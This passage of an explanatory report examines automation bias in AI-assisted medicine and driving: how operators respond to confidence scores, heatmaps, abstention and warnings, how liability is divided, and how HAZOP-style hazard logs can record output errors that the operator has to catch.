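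Operators in other settings also gain confidence that doesn't match the accuracy of their tools. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians with a diagnostic aid were right 62.5% of the time when the aid was right and 40.0% when it was wrong, but their confidence did not follow the aid's accuracy. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people felt slightly more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high. Explaining the AI's uncertainty to them changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI.

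### Heatmaps and explanations

Designers have also tried to help operators by showing why the software reached its answer. For images, this often means a *heatmap*, a coloured overlay on the areas that most influenced the output. If the software classified a lung as diseased because of something outside the lung, the clinician should be able to see that and reject the answer.

In an early large test, explanations did not reduce the harm from biased AI models. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortness of breath. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. Some predictions came from models the researchers had deliberately biased.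 According to Patient Safety Learning's 2023 summary of the same name, accuracy rose by 4.4 points with an ordinary model and explanations, and fell by 11.3 points with a biased model.

The explanations did contain the evidence the clinicians needed. They highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. But a clinician still had to notice that the highlighted area was irrelevant and conclude that the prediction was unreliable. She could instead have taken the highlighting as a sign of careful analysis.

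The clinicians in that study took part in 2022 and early 2023. Explanations have changed since then, so the result is weak evidence about software that gives explanations in words. Studies of heatmaps have continued to find little benefit. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with a heatmap added, but the last increase was not statistically significant.

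In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) asked 94 radiographers and radiography students to look for fractures and other abnormalities in X-rays of the hand and arm. They judged each image first alone and then with a heatmap, and after seeing the whole examination they received the AI's diagnosis with a percentage confidence. On examinations with an abnormality, average accuracy fell from 65.85% to 57.62% with the heatmap, then rose to 72.35% after the diagnosis.

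The experiment can't separate the effect of the percentage from that of the diagnosis, because everyone received both together. The participants also judged single images before the diagnosis and whole examinations after it. A fracture may be visible from one angle and not from another, so some of the improvement may come from seeing all the images. The fall with the heatmap is more reliable, because the participants judged the same single images both times.

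The AI in this experiment had done well on its original test images but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations. It correctly diagnosed one abnormal examination with 83.6% confidence but wrongly declared another clear with 99.3% confidence. A participant who double-checked only the less confident answer would have missed the error. On the examinations that the AI got wrong, students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points from their unaided to their final judgements, and qualified radiographers' accuracy fell by 4.3 points.

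Explanations in words can also raise confidence without improving decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, although the explanation made them more confident. They had heard that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they would probably have done better by accepting every answer.

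The kind of explanation seems to matter. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching between the person's answer and the AI's by 12%. The paper also cites Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), who found that explanations help most when they show where the AI might fail. A heatmap over a fracture-free area of bone doesn't show a radiographer where the software might fail, because the software highlights something whether or not it is right.

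### Warnings that the software can be wrong

An easier remedy is to tell operators that the software makes mistakes. Skitka's students and the drivers in the Volvo experiment had heard such warnings, and many of them still failed to correct the software's errors.

Wording the warning more strongly can help. In laboratory experiments, psychologists trained volunteers with no medical background to find cancers pasted into mammograms. Red boxes represented the software's marks. Telling the volunteers that the boxes could cause them to miss a cancer made no difference. In another experiment, they told one group that the boxes were often incorrect and to ignore them, and told another group to use them. When the boxes were wrong, the first group missed fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms. It still found as many cancers as the second group when the boxes were right.

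In that experiment, half of the images contained a cancer. When the psychologists repeated it with cancers in only 10% of images, the strong warning still reduced false alarms but no longer reduced missed cancers. Cancers are far rarer in real screening, so a warning there would probably help least with missed cancers, which are the most serious errors. A hospital would also find it awkward to tell staff to ignore software it had bought.

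The experiments give little reason to accept a warning as a safeguard in a hazard analysis. The effect on misses was measured in 20 volunteers per group, and nobody tested whether it would last. A reader who hears the warning once and then sees thousands of helpful marks over several months has good reason to discount it.

### Withholding doubtful outputs

The software could instead give no answer when it is likely to be wrong, but clinicians have noticed that it seldom does. A radiologist interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained, "The software will never say that it doesn't know."

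*Abstention* means the system withholds an output and tells the operator it has done so. Developers usually evaluate it by simulation, combining the system's results on the cases it answers with clinicians' unaided results on the rest. This assumes that clinicians who are told the system has abstained do as well as they would without the system.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians. Each clinician chose treatments for nine patients with acute respiratory failure, presented as written cases. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease), and a patient could have any combination of them or none. Each cause has its own standard treatment, so the clinicians made three decisions per patient.

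The clinicians treated the first three patients without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw a score from 0 to 100 for every cause, even when the score was wrong. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong scores. Those 134 clinicians first had to tick a box confirming that a deferral meant the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". The results below cover only the decisions where the AI's prediction was wrong or was one of the few correct ones that the researchers withheld.

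| | Clinician alone | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld with notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong predictions recovered only part of the lost accuracy. The remaining gap, 55% compared with 62% unaided, could be chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatments back to the unaided level but did not reduce missed ones, so for a patient who needed treatment, the deferral message was as harmful as a wrong score that pointed to "unlikely".

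Of every 100 patients who need a treatment, unaided clinicians in this experiment would leave 31 untreated, and clinicians who saw the deferral message would leave 42 untreated. A developer who used the unaided figure to simulate abstention would overlook the 11 additional untreated patients. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in this condition, so the errors that abstention prevents may be the less serious ones.

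They suggest that clinicians may have read the deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, despite the box they had ticked. Or the conditions with a score may have come to mind more easily than the one without. But clinicians had to rate the likelihood of all three conditions for every patient, so they can't simply have forgotten the one without a score.

The effect seemed to depend on experience. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool at work, and by only 2 points among the 78 who had. People may learn with experience what a deferral means. But the experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be physicians, and the researchers did not test the difference for statistical significance.

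The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, so none of the wrong ones were shown, and only about 11% of the withheld predictions were correct. A real system would do worse, because it has to estimate which of its outputs are wrong and would show some errors. On the other hand, the clinicians were answering an online survey, and might have looked harder at a real patient when the software withheld its prediction.

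Abstention has worked better when there is only one question to answer. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), people judged wildlife conservation data while an AI system left some cases to them. The researchers varied whether people saw the AI's prediction on those cases and whether they were told it had deferred, and these messages significantly affected accuracy. Jabbour and colleagues say that deferral reduced the harm from inaccurate AI in that study, and they suspect that clinicians reacted differently because they saw some predictions and not others.

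### The case for showing confidence

The best argument for displaying confidence is that operators have to divide their attention, and a mark alone is a crude guide. In the programme of 100,000 women, 60 cancers lie among 92,502 unmarked cases. Suppose that the software's scores placed half of those cancers (an invented figure) in the highest-scoring 5% of unmarked cases. Those 4,625 cases would contain 30 cancers, or one in 154, about the average risk in the whole programme. The reader could search them as carefully as she would without software and still save time on the rest.

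Software may also be least certain when operators most need a warning. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* studied doctors who examined the esophagus with AI help. Doctors who wrongly changed their minds after incorrect AI guidance tended to be less confident, and the AI's own assessments were often unstable in the same cases. Showing doctors this instability might have prevented some of the changes, but the study did not test that.

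Several experiments have found that showing confidence can help. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites a medical study by Tschandl and colleagues (2020) in which AI help improved diagnosis more when it came with confidence scores. *Beyond Accuracy* reports that people decide better with an AI whose confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

People may also learn to correct for misleading scores. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), an online experiment of about nine minutes, people did a visual task and checked an AI's answers, which came with confidence scores. The researchers made the scores informative enough for an ideal observer to tell right answers from wrong ones 97% of the time. In the standard version, right answers typically had scores of about 73% and wrong ones about 27%. Jabbour and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that people learn from experience how far to trust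 an AI.

Real displays are seldom so informative, as the 99.3% error in the X-ray study shows. Operators also learn less from experience when they don't find out whether they were right. A screening reader may not learn for years, or ever, that she missed a cancer.

Designers could also adjust confidence scores to suit the people who read them. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk, people tend to treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reports that people made better decisions when the researchers used this theory to correct a calibrated model's scores. It also cites a survey in which people did better with AI that appeared more confident than it should have.

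Overstated confidence can help if operators ignore good advice, as physicians with GPT-4 apparently did in the trial by Goh and colleagues. But it helps by making people accept more answers, including wrong ones. A hazard analyst would therefore want to know how many more wrong answers they accept, which an average improvement in accuracy doesn't show.

Results on confidence are mixed, even in recent work. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer. Differences between experiments in how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones, and in whether people had time to learn what the scores meant, may explain much of the disagreement. A manufacturer that wants credit for a confidence display should therefore test it with its own software and with operators who have used it for some time.

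### Which uses of confidence belong on the hazard list

The same answer can have different effects depending on the confidence shown beside it, so a list of wrong outputs would leave out some of the failures in these studies. Analysts should record four failure modes separately.

| Mode | What the operator sees | How it can lead to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Confidently wrong | A wrong output with high confidence | She accepts it, or becomes surer of her own mistake |
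| Correct with low confidence | A right output with low confidence | She dismisses it or acts too late |
| Withheld with notice | A message that the system has abstained | She takes the message as a sign that nothing is wrong |
| Withheld without notice | Nothing | She treats the case as one that the system has cleared |

Confidently wrong outputs need the most attention where the operator can't easily check them. Removing the confidence rating would not remove the hazard, because operators also follow wrong outputs that carry no rating, as the radiologists did in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. An analyst can look for confidently wrong outputs by examining the software's errors with the highest stated confidence, separately for each kind of case.

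A correct output with low confidence would pass an accuracy test, and there is little direct evidence that it causes harm. Taib and colleagues' readers may have dismissed false marks because the scores were low. If so, they would probably dismiss a real cancer with the same low score, and a threshold that spares healthy women would leave some women with cancer undiagnosed.

When a system withholds an output and notifies the operator, the analyst should use the operator's performance after the notice. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on calibrating medical AI, similarly describes deferral as moving errors rather than removing them. It also says that regulators and professional bodies expect developers to describe uncertainty and deferral for each case.

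An output withheld without notice is worse because the operator has no reason to change how she works. Suppose the mammogram software silently fails to process 1% of the images. Those 1,000 women have the average risk of one in 167, but the reader cannot distinguish them from women with a risk of one in 1,540. About six of the 1,000 have cancer. If the reader searches as she does when the software has cleared a case, she finds two or three of the six, whereas she would find about four working alone. A "not analysed" message would correct her belief about the risk, but the manufacturer would then have to test how readers respond to it.

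## Does dividing responsibility weaken the check?

Makers of machine-learning systems usually state that the user remains responsible for the decision. This can mean that she has to check the output, or that she will be blamed if a wrong output causes harm. It leaves open who should record failed checks and who should act on those records. Organisations often give these jobs to different people, and a person can be blamed for an error she could not have caught.

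### A second reader who sees the first reader's marks

In many breast screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and arbitration settles their disagreements. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) tested a different arrangement, in which the second reader sees the first reader's marks and makes the final decision. The first reader was either one of five radiologists or a commercial AI system. Four other radiologists, as second readers, each read the images of all 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer, and could keep, remove or add marks.

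The researchers displayed all marks as identical boxes and told the second reader in only half of the cases whether they came from AI. Counting each breast separately gave 1,760 observations.

| First reader's result | Observations | Second reader's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 52 | Found 20, missed 32 |
| Marked a cancer | 316 | Kept 303, dismissed 13 |
| Marked a healthy breast | 394 | Cleared 193, kept 201 |
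| Left a healthy breast unmarked | 998 | Left 943, raised a false alarm on 55 |

The final decision missed a cancer in 45 of the 368 observations that involved one, a miss rate of 12%. These misses made up 2.6% of all observations.

Both readers missed the cancer in 32 of the 45 cases. The first readers missed 14% of the cancers, so if the second readers had independently missed the same share, both would have missed about seven. Some cancers were probably hard for everyone, and the second readers may also have searched unmarked images less carefully. The study can't separate these explanations because every second reader saw the first reader's marks.

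In the other 13 observations, the first reader had marked the cancer and the second reader dismissed the mark. The AI made all 13 of those marks, although it did only about half of the first readings. The published detection rates imply that about 27 cancers went undetected when the AI read first and about 17 when a radiologist did. The AI had therefore marked nearly half of the cancers that were missed when it read first.

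The second readers had a reason to distrust the AI, which wrongly marked 28.5% of healthy breasts, compared with 15.5% for the radiologists. After allowing for whether the first reading was right, the second readers were more likely to reach the correct decision when the first reading came from the AI, mainly because they cleared more of its false marks. But anyone who discounts a source because it raises many false alarms will probably discount some of its correct findings too. Overall, the final decision was right in 80.8% of observations when the AI read first and 85.0% when a radiologist did.

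Telling the second readers who had read first seemed to help. They corrected errors in 19.1% of cases when they knew and 13.6% when they did not. These percentages match 84 and 60 out of 440 readings, so they appear to be shares of all readings, including those with nothing to correct. The catch rates in the table were 38% for missed cancers and 49% for false marks. Knowing who had read first made no visible difference to the number of dismissed cancers, which was seven with disclosure and six without.

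Cancer is far rarer in real screening, and readers there can usually compare a woman's images with her earlier ones, so these rates may not carry over. The researchers' affiliations include Hera-MI, which makes the AI.

### Two people watching the same aid

A second person may help less than an analyst expects, even when both people are watching at the same time. In another of her simulated-flight experiments, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, in which a co-pilot shared the monitoring and also did multiplication problems. The pairs missed about as many events and followed about as many wrong recommendations as the students working alone. Ninety-six crews are too few to rule out a small benefit, but the second person did not halve the errors.

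Skitka also tried three ways of making people check. She told some students that they must verify every recommendation, and for some she added the word "Verify" to each recommendation on the screen. Neither measure had a significant effect. Students who were taught about omission and commission errors followed fewer wrong recommendations, an average of 2.59 of six compared with 3.84 for students with the ordinary training, but they missed just as many of the events that the aid failed to announce. When the aid gives no recommendation, nothing reminds the operator to check.

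### Does accountability make people check?

Operators may check more if they know they will have to justify their decisions. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with students using an imperfect automated aid. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors than students who were not.

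*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar result in simulated combat identification. Fifty-two students used an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but the difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their performance.

Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on airline pilots did not reduce their errors, although pilots who felt accountable made fewer. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also reported less bias among people who felt accountable. Pilots already answer for their passengers' lives, so an experimenter's questions about their performance probably added little. Reminding a hospital's doctors of their legal responsibility may also have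 little effect.

The effect of accountability also depends on what people have to answer for. In a review of the research, Lerner (2003) describes conditions under which accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes it worse. An operator who must justify how she reached a decision has a reason to look at the evidence. If she expects criticism only when she departs from the software's advice, agreeing with it is safer for her.

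A decision aid can also make its user feel less responsible. In Skitka's first experiment, students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. They may have checked less because they felt less responsible, or they may have been explaining their behaviour afterwards. Cummings, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warns designers of military systems that users with a weaker sense of moral agency may become less accountable for their actions.

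### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term for a person who takes the blame for a system they only partly controlled, and so protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot pulled the nose up until the wings stalled. The nose then rose so far that the computer rejected the readings and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion. According to Elish, the certification rules count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time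 to take over, so under those rules the pilots were the only part of the system that could have malfunctioned.

She also discusses the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The software misclassified Herzberg, and the Volvo's own emergency braking was disabled while Uber's software was driving. Soon after the crash, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation (Brand, 2026, *How to adopt AI responsibly in your clinical practice*).

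A critic could reply that the safety driver's whole job was to watch the road, and the video showed her looking down. Blaming her may be fair. Elish accepts that people have to answer for accidents because machines can't, but she objects that "human error" usually means an operator's error and seldom a designer's. If investigators look only at the safety driver's mistakes, the next driver will supervise a car with the same design.

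Operators aren't always blamed. In the 1980s a computerised radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the accidents became public only after months of inquiry, and that the technicians could not see the malfunction. She also limits her claim to public perceptions of blame, so her cases can't show how courts divide liability.

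### Clinicians as liability sinks

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, apply a similar argument to English law. They argue that a clinician may absorb legal liability for AI advice she could not properly assess, as a heat sink absorbs heat. Lawton, who heads clinical AI at a hospital trust, lists being "a potential liability sink" among his competing interests.

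The argument depends on whom a harmed patient would choose to sue. To win against the software company, the patient has to identify a defect in an opaque program, which requires expensive experts. The main product-liability statute, from 1987, also seems not to count software as a product unless it comes with hardware. A negligence claim against the doctor needs less evidence, and her employer has the money to pay. But the employer is liable for her mistake only if she is found to be at fault.

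The worry about liability sinks remains even though employers pay and few clinicians will lose their savings, because a finding of negligence can damage a career. Lawton and colleagues expect some clinicians to switch the software off in response. They would prefer software that predicts the results of each treatment instead of recommending one, so that the clinician makes a real decision and can reasonably answer for it.

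Another reply is that following AI advice may protect a doctor from malpractice liability. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues asked 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians to judge a fictional malpractice case (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). In the case, a patient with ovarian cancer came to harm after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's advice on her chemotherapy dose. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7.

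| AI's advice and doctor's decision | US adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard dose, accepted | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | 5.03 | 5.79 |

The doctor who rejected the standard dose went against both the AI's advice and normal practice, so rejecting the advice can't explain all of that doctor's low rating. For non-standard doses, the US adults and the German physicians judged accepting and rejecting the advice about equally. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from using AI.

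That is reassuring for a doctor who follows the AI, but less so for the patient. No group in the table rated acceptance below rejection, even though the patient was harmed every time. If real courts behave similarly, a doctor who doubts the advice gains little legal protection by rejecting it. Mondaq's *Doctors bots and the buck* reports that Medical Protection, which supports doctors facing claims, fears they could be sued for either rejecting good advice or following bad advice.

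### What jurors think of a radiologist who disagrees

In a randomised experiment, more than 1,300 people read hypothetical malpractice cases in which a radiologist had missed an abnormality. They were more inclined to hold the radiologist liable if AI had detected it. The lead author, Michael Bernstein, said this could leave a radiologist worse off than having no AI at all, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Mock jurors were more lenient when the radiologist had agreed with the AI, or when the jurors learned the AI's error rates, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

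The software's error rate matters because jurors already know how the case ended. In the screening programme of 100,000 women described earlier, the software made nearly 13 false marks for every correct one. A radiologist in that programme who dismisses a mark is usually right, but the jury sees only the mark she was wrong to dismiss.

In a follow-up experiment, nearly 300 mock jurors considered a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of those told that the radiologist had read the scan once held the radiologist liable, compared with 53% of those told about two readings. The bleed was missed in both versions, so the second reading reduced the blame without helping the patient. A second reading might help real patients, but this experiment could not test that. According to AJMC (2026), the experiment also did not cover cases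 in which the AI misses the abnormality.

### How fear of liability makes false positives worse

These attitudes give a radiologist a reason to recall a woman even when she thinks the AI's mark on the image is false. If she dismisses the mark and is wrong, a lawyer can show it to the jury. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some hospitals keep the AI's findings permanently on the stored images. It also cites a survey in which 52% of breast-imaging specialists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

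In the same screening programme, the software marks 540 women with cancer and 6,958 without. Suppose (all the rates are invented) that readers who don't fear lawsuits dismiss 95% of the false marks and recall 90% of the women with marked cancers, while worried readers dismiss 85% and recall 94%. The worried readers would find about 22 more cancers and recall about 700 more healthy women, or about 32 for every extra cancer.

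A programme with spare capacity might accept that exchange, but in one whose clinics are already full, it would delay care for women with cancer. Experienced readers dismissed false marks in laboratory studies, but they faced no risk of a lawsuit, so the rates measured there may be too optimistic for a working clinic. An analyst should therefore not treat false marks as nearly harmless for either programme.

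### The Florida Autopilot verdict

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault for a fatal crash to the driver and 33% to the manufacturer, Tesla. The driver had been using Autopilot in a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, in 2019 when he reached for a phone he had dropped. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. The jury set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Tesla argued that the driver, who was pressing the accelerator, was solely to blame, and said it would appeal.

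An attentive driver might have prevented this crash entirely, and so might a car that refused to operate on that road or stopped by itself. Shares of fault have to add up to 100%, so they can't measure how much of the risk each party could have removed. A hazard analyst therefore can't use the 33% the jury assigned to Tesla to decide how much effort Tesla's part of the problem deserves.

Splitting responsibility can remove a maker's financial reason to fix a hazard. Suppose a $2 million repair would prevent $5 million of harm. A maker that expects to pay a third of the losses would save only about $1.7 million, less than the repair costs. Punitive damages can restore the incentive. They brought Tesla's total bill under the verdict to nearly twice the compensation for the whole crash.

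### Arrests based on face-recognition leads

Police forces that use face recognition often tell officers that a match is only a lead. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, who was innocent, for stealing watches from a shop, after software matched a still from security video to his old driving-licence photo. The report on the match stated that it was not a positive identification and did not justify an arrest. Before the arrest, police put his photo in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who picked him although she had seen the theft only on video.

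The line-up drew on the same evidence as the software, although it looked like a separate check. A face-recognition search picks out people who resemble the person in the image, so an innocent match will usually look like the culprit to a witness too. Williams's whereabouts at the time of the theft would have been independent evidence.

The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that 15 of 23 US police departments with detailed records had arrested people after facial recognition matches, with no independent evidence against them. In a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police agreed not to arrest anyone on a match alone, or on a line-up that follows directly from one. The warning on the report had made officers responsible for checking the match but had not ruled out using such a line-up as the check.

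### Who keeps the hazard record

The National Health Service in England divides the safety record between the maker of health software and the organisation that uses it. Under the standard DCB0129, the maker must identify hazards to patients, reduce the risks and document both. DCB0160 places similar duties on the hospital or other organisation that deploys the software. Each must appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer, keep a *hazard log* and write a safety case explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. The hazard log is a running list of hazards, their causes and the measures that control them.

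Dividing responsibility makes sense because the maker knows how the software fails, and the hospital knows who will use it and how busy they are. But both can end up listing the clinician as the control in their hazard logs. For example, the maker might write that radiologists will find any cancer the software leaves unmarked, and the hospital might copy the entry. Both would then rely on the same radiologist, and neither may have measured how many of these cancers she finds. The maker can't measure this at every hospital, so the hospital needs to check the assumption with its own staff and tell the maker what it finds. Without such reports, a maker may know little about how its product fails in use. Ford, for instance, took weeks to learn of two fatal BlueCruise crashes.

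Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act also divides the work. Providers of high-risk systems, the category that the act regulates most strictly, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the user organisation to take. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the act calls "automation bias".

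In Skitka's results, teaching students about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. If this holds for professionals, requiring awareness offers only limited protection, because an overseer who is aware of the bias may still miss whatever the system fails to flag. The duty to make overriding possible also does not protect a doctor whom jurors would blame for overriding.

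Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national lawmakers can exempt uses such as policing if they consider the rule disproportionate. A second reviewer would not have helped Williams much if both reviewers had compared the same two photos.

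None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026, as the National Law Review reported. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

### When "the user remains responsible" reduces risk

Making the user responsible can reduce risk if she can check the output but otherwise wouldn't. The detective in Detroit had time, authority and access to other evidence, so a rule requiring him to produce some of that evidence before an arrest could have protected Williams. The student experiments also support holding people accountable for the accuracy of their decisions, and the students had gauges that gave them a reliable way to check.

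The same rule merely shifts blame when the user lacks the time or the evidence to do better. In 16 collisions that NHTSA examined, Autopilot gave up control on average less than a second before impact. A driver can't stop in that time, whatever her legal responsibility. She could have watched the road earlier, but making her responsible for doing so doesn't keep her attentive after months in which she has rarely had to intervene. A physician who has never seen the data behind a recommendation is in a similar position, which is why the FDA asks whether she can independently review its basis.

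Blame can also make a capable check worse. If jurors punish a radiologist more severely for dismissing a correct mark than for missing a cancer that nobody marked, she has a reason to spend her time on the marks. Even without the risk of a lawsuit, Sossavi and colleagues' readers missed 32 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had left unmarked.

A manufacturer that lists the user's responsibility as a safeguard should measure whether stating that responsibility changes how many errors operators catch. It could give operators the same mix of right and wrong outputs with and without the statement, then count how many wrong outputs they correct and how many right ones they reject. If neither count changes, the statement can stay in the contract, but the manufacturer should not list it as a safeguard in the hazard log.

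## Deciding which output errors to record as hazards

Anyone who keeps a hazard log has to decide which output errors go into it and how far to rely on the operator to catch each one. An analyst can draw on all three views of the operator by working in four steps:

1. List the ways the output can depart from what its designers intended.
2. For each one, establish what the operator sees, what independent evidence she has, how much time she has and what it costs her to disagree.
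3. Estimate the catch rate.
4. Decide whether the deviation can cause a hazard, and how urgent it is.

Some of this procedure is established practice. Chemical plants have used the listing method for about 50 years, nuclear analysts have a standard way to estimate how often one error follows another, and airports test their staff with planted threats. The four questions, the use of the nuclear method on a model's output, and the table comparing the three views are a new synthesis. Nobody has validated the whole procedure. The examples below are a tool that marks mammograms and a function that keeps a car in its lane.

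### Listing deviations with guidewords

The method for listing errors is hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP). A team of experts divides a system into parts and combines each part's attributes, such as flow or timing, with *guidewords* such as "none", "more", "less", "other than" and "late". Each combination that makes sense is a *deviation*, and the team looks for its causes, consequences and possible remedies.

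*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) adapted HAZOP for systems that contain machine learning. Its example was an underwater vehicle that finds its dock with a camera and an object detector. Combining the guide word "no" with "action" described a failure in which the vehicle does nothing while the current pushes it off course. One cause was the camera sending no data, and one remedy was a second guidance system that uses sound.

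They also applied guidewords to the process of building the model, where "less" means too little data, and added new ones such as "wrong", "incomplete" and "perturbed" (for data that an attacker has altered). But their vehicle docks by itself, so the human errors they consider are mostly made by developers, such as mislabelling training images. To find hazards that involve an operator, an analyst has to apply the guidewords to whatever information reaches the operator.

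| Guideword | Mammogram marking tool | Lane-centring function |
|---|---|---|
| None | It leaves a cancer unmarked | It stops steering |
| More | It marks many healthy areas | It steers too hard |
| Less | It gives a cancer a low score | It steers too little for a bend |
| Other than | It marks the wrong place | It follows the edge of an exit lane |
| Late | Its marks appear after the reader has decided | It asks the driver to take over just as the markings end |
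| As intended | It marks a cancer correctly | It steers correctly for an hour |

The last row is an addition to the standard HAZOP guidewords. As Qi and colleagues explain, HAZOP assumes that problems arise only when something deviates from the design. But an accurate output can also contribute to a hazard, and an analyst who uses only the standard guidewords would never consider that case.

Qi and colleagues acknowledge that experts can reasonably choose different guidewords for the same problem. A low score for a cancer could count as "less", or as "none" if it keeps the mark off the screen. The choice doesn't matter much as long as the problem gets onto the list.

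### What the operator can do about each deviation

The four questions help an analyst judge whether an operator could catch a deviation. The table answers them for two errors of each system.

| Deviation | What the operator sees | Independent evidence | Time | Cost of disagreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer left unmarked | An image that seems clear | The X-ray, which the tool also used, and any earlier images | About a minute | A longer search of every unmarked image |
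| Healthy tissue marked | A mark, perhaps with a score | The tissue under the mark | About a minute, shared with other marks | Possible blame if the mark proves right |
| Function follows the wrong lane line | Smooth steering | The road layout, signs and other traffic | A few seconds | Turning the wheel, which switches some systems off |
| Function steers hard towards the next lane | A sudden pull on the wheel | The movement of the car | Perhaps a second | Little, if she is strong enough |

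Judging whether an operator has independent evidence takes the most care. A person reading a mammogram has the same image as the tool, so dense tissue may keep both from detecting a cancer. An earlier mammogram is better evidence because it can show a change that isn't visible in the new image alone.

One mistake tends to lead to another when people keep the same wrong picture of the situation, according to Whaley and Kelly's (2012) *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, which advises analysts on a method for estimating human error in nuclear plants. New information helps only if it changes that picture, and operators who explain it away are as likely to go wrong as before.

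Whaley and Kelly give the example of a reactor that loses cooling water while shut down. If the operators disbelieve the falling water level, the pumps will later start to draw in vapour and set off alarms. Whaley and Kelly judge this enough to make the operators reconsider, so they treat the operators' next response as independent of their first mistake. A reader who misses a cancer that the software did not mark gets no such warning. A driver whose car follows the wrong line gets one when she sees the barrier ahead, but it may come too late.

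### Estimating a catch rate without data

If researchers have measured how often similar operators catch the same kind of error, an analyst should start with that figure. For example, screening readers recalled 39% of the cancers that an AI tool had left unmarked. For a lane-centring function that gently follows the wrong line, the available evidence comes from crashes, which don't show how many drivers corrected the steering.

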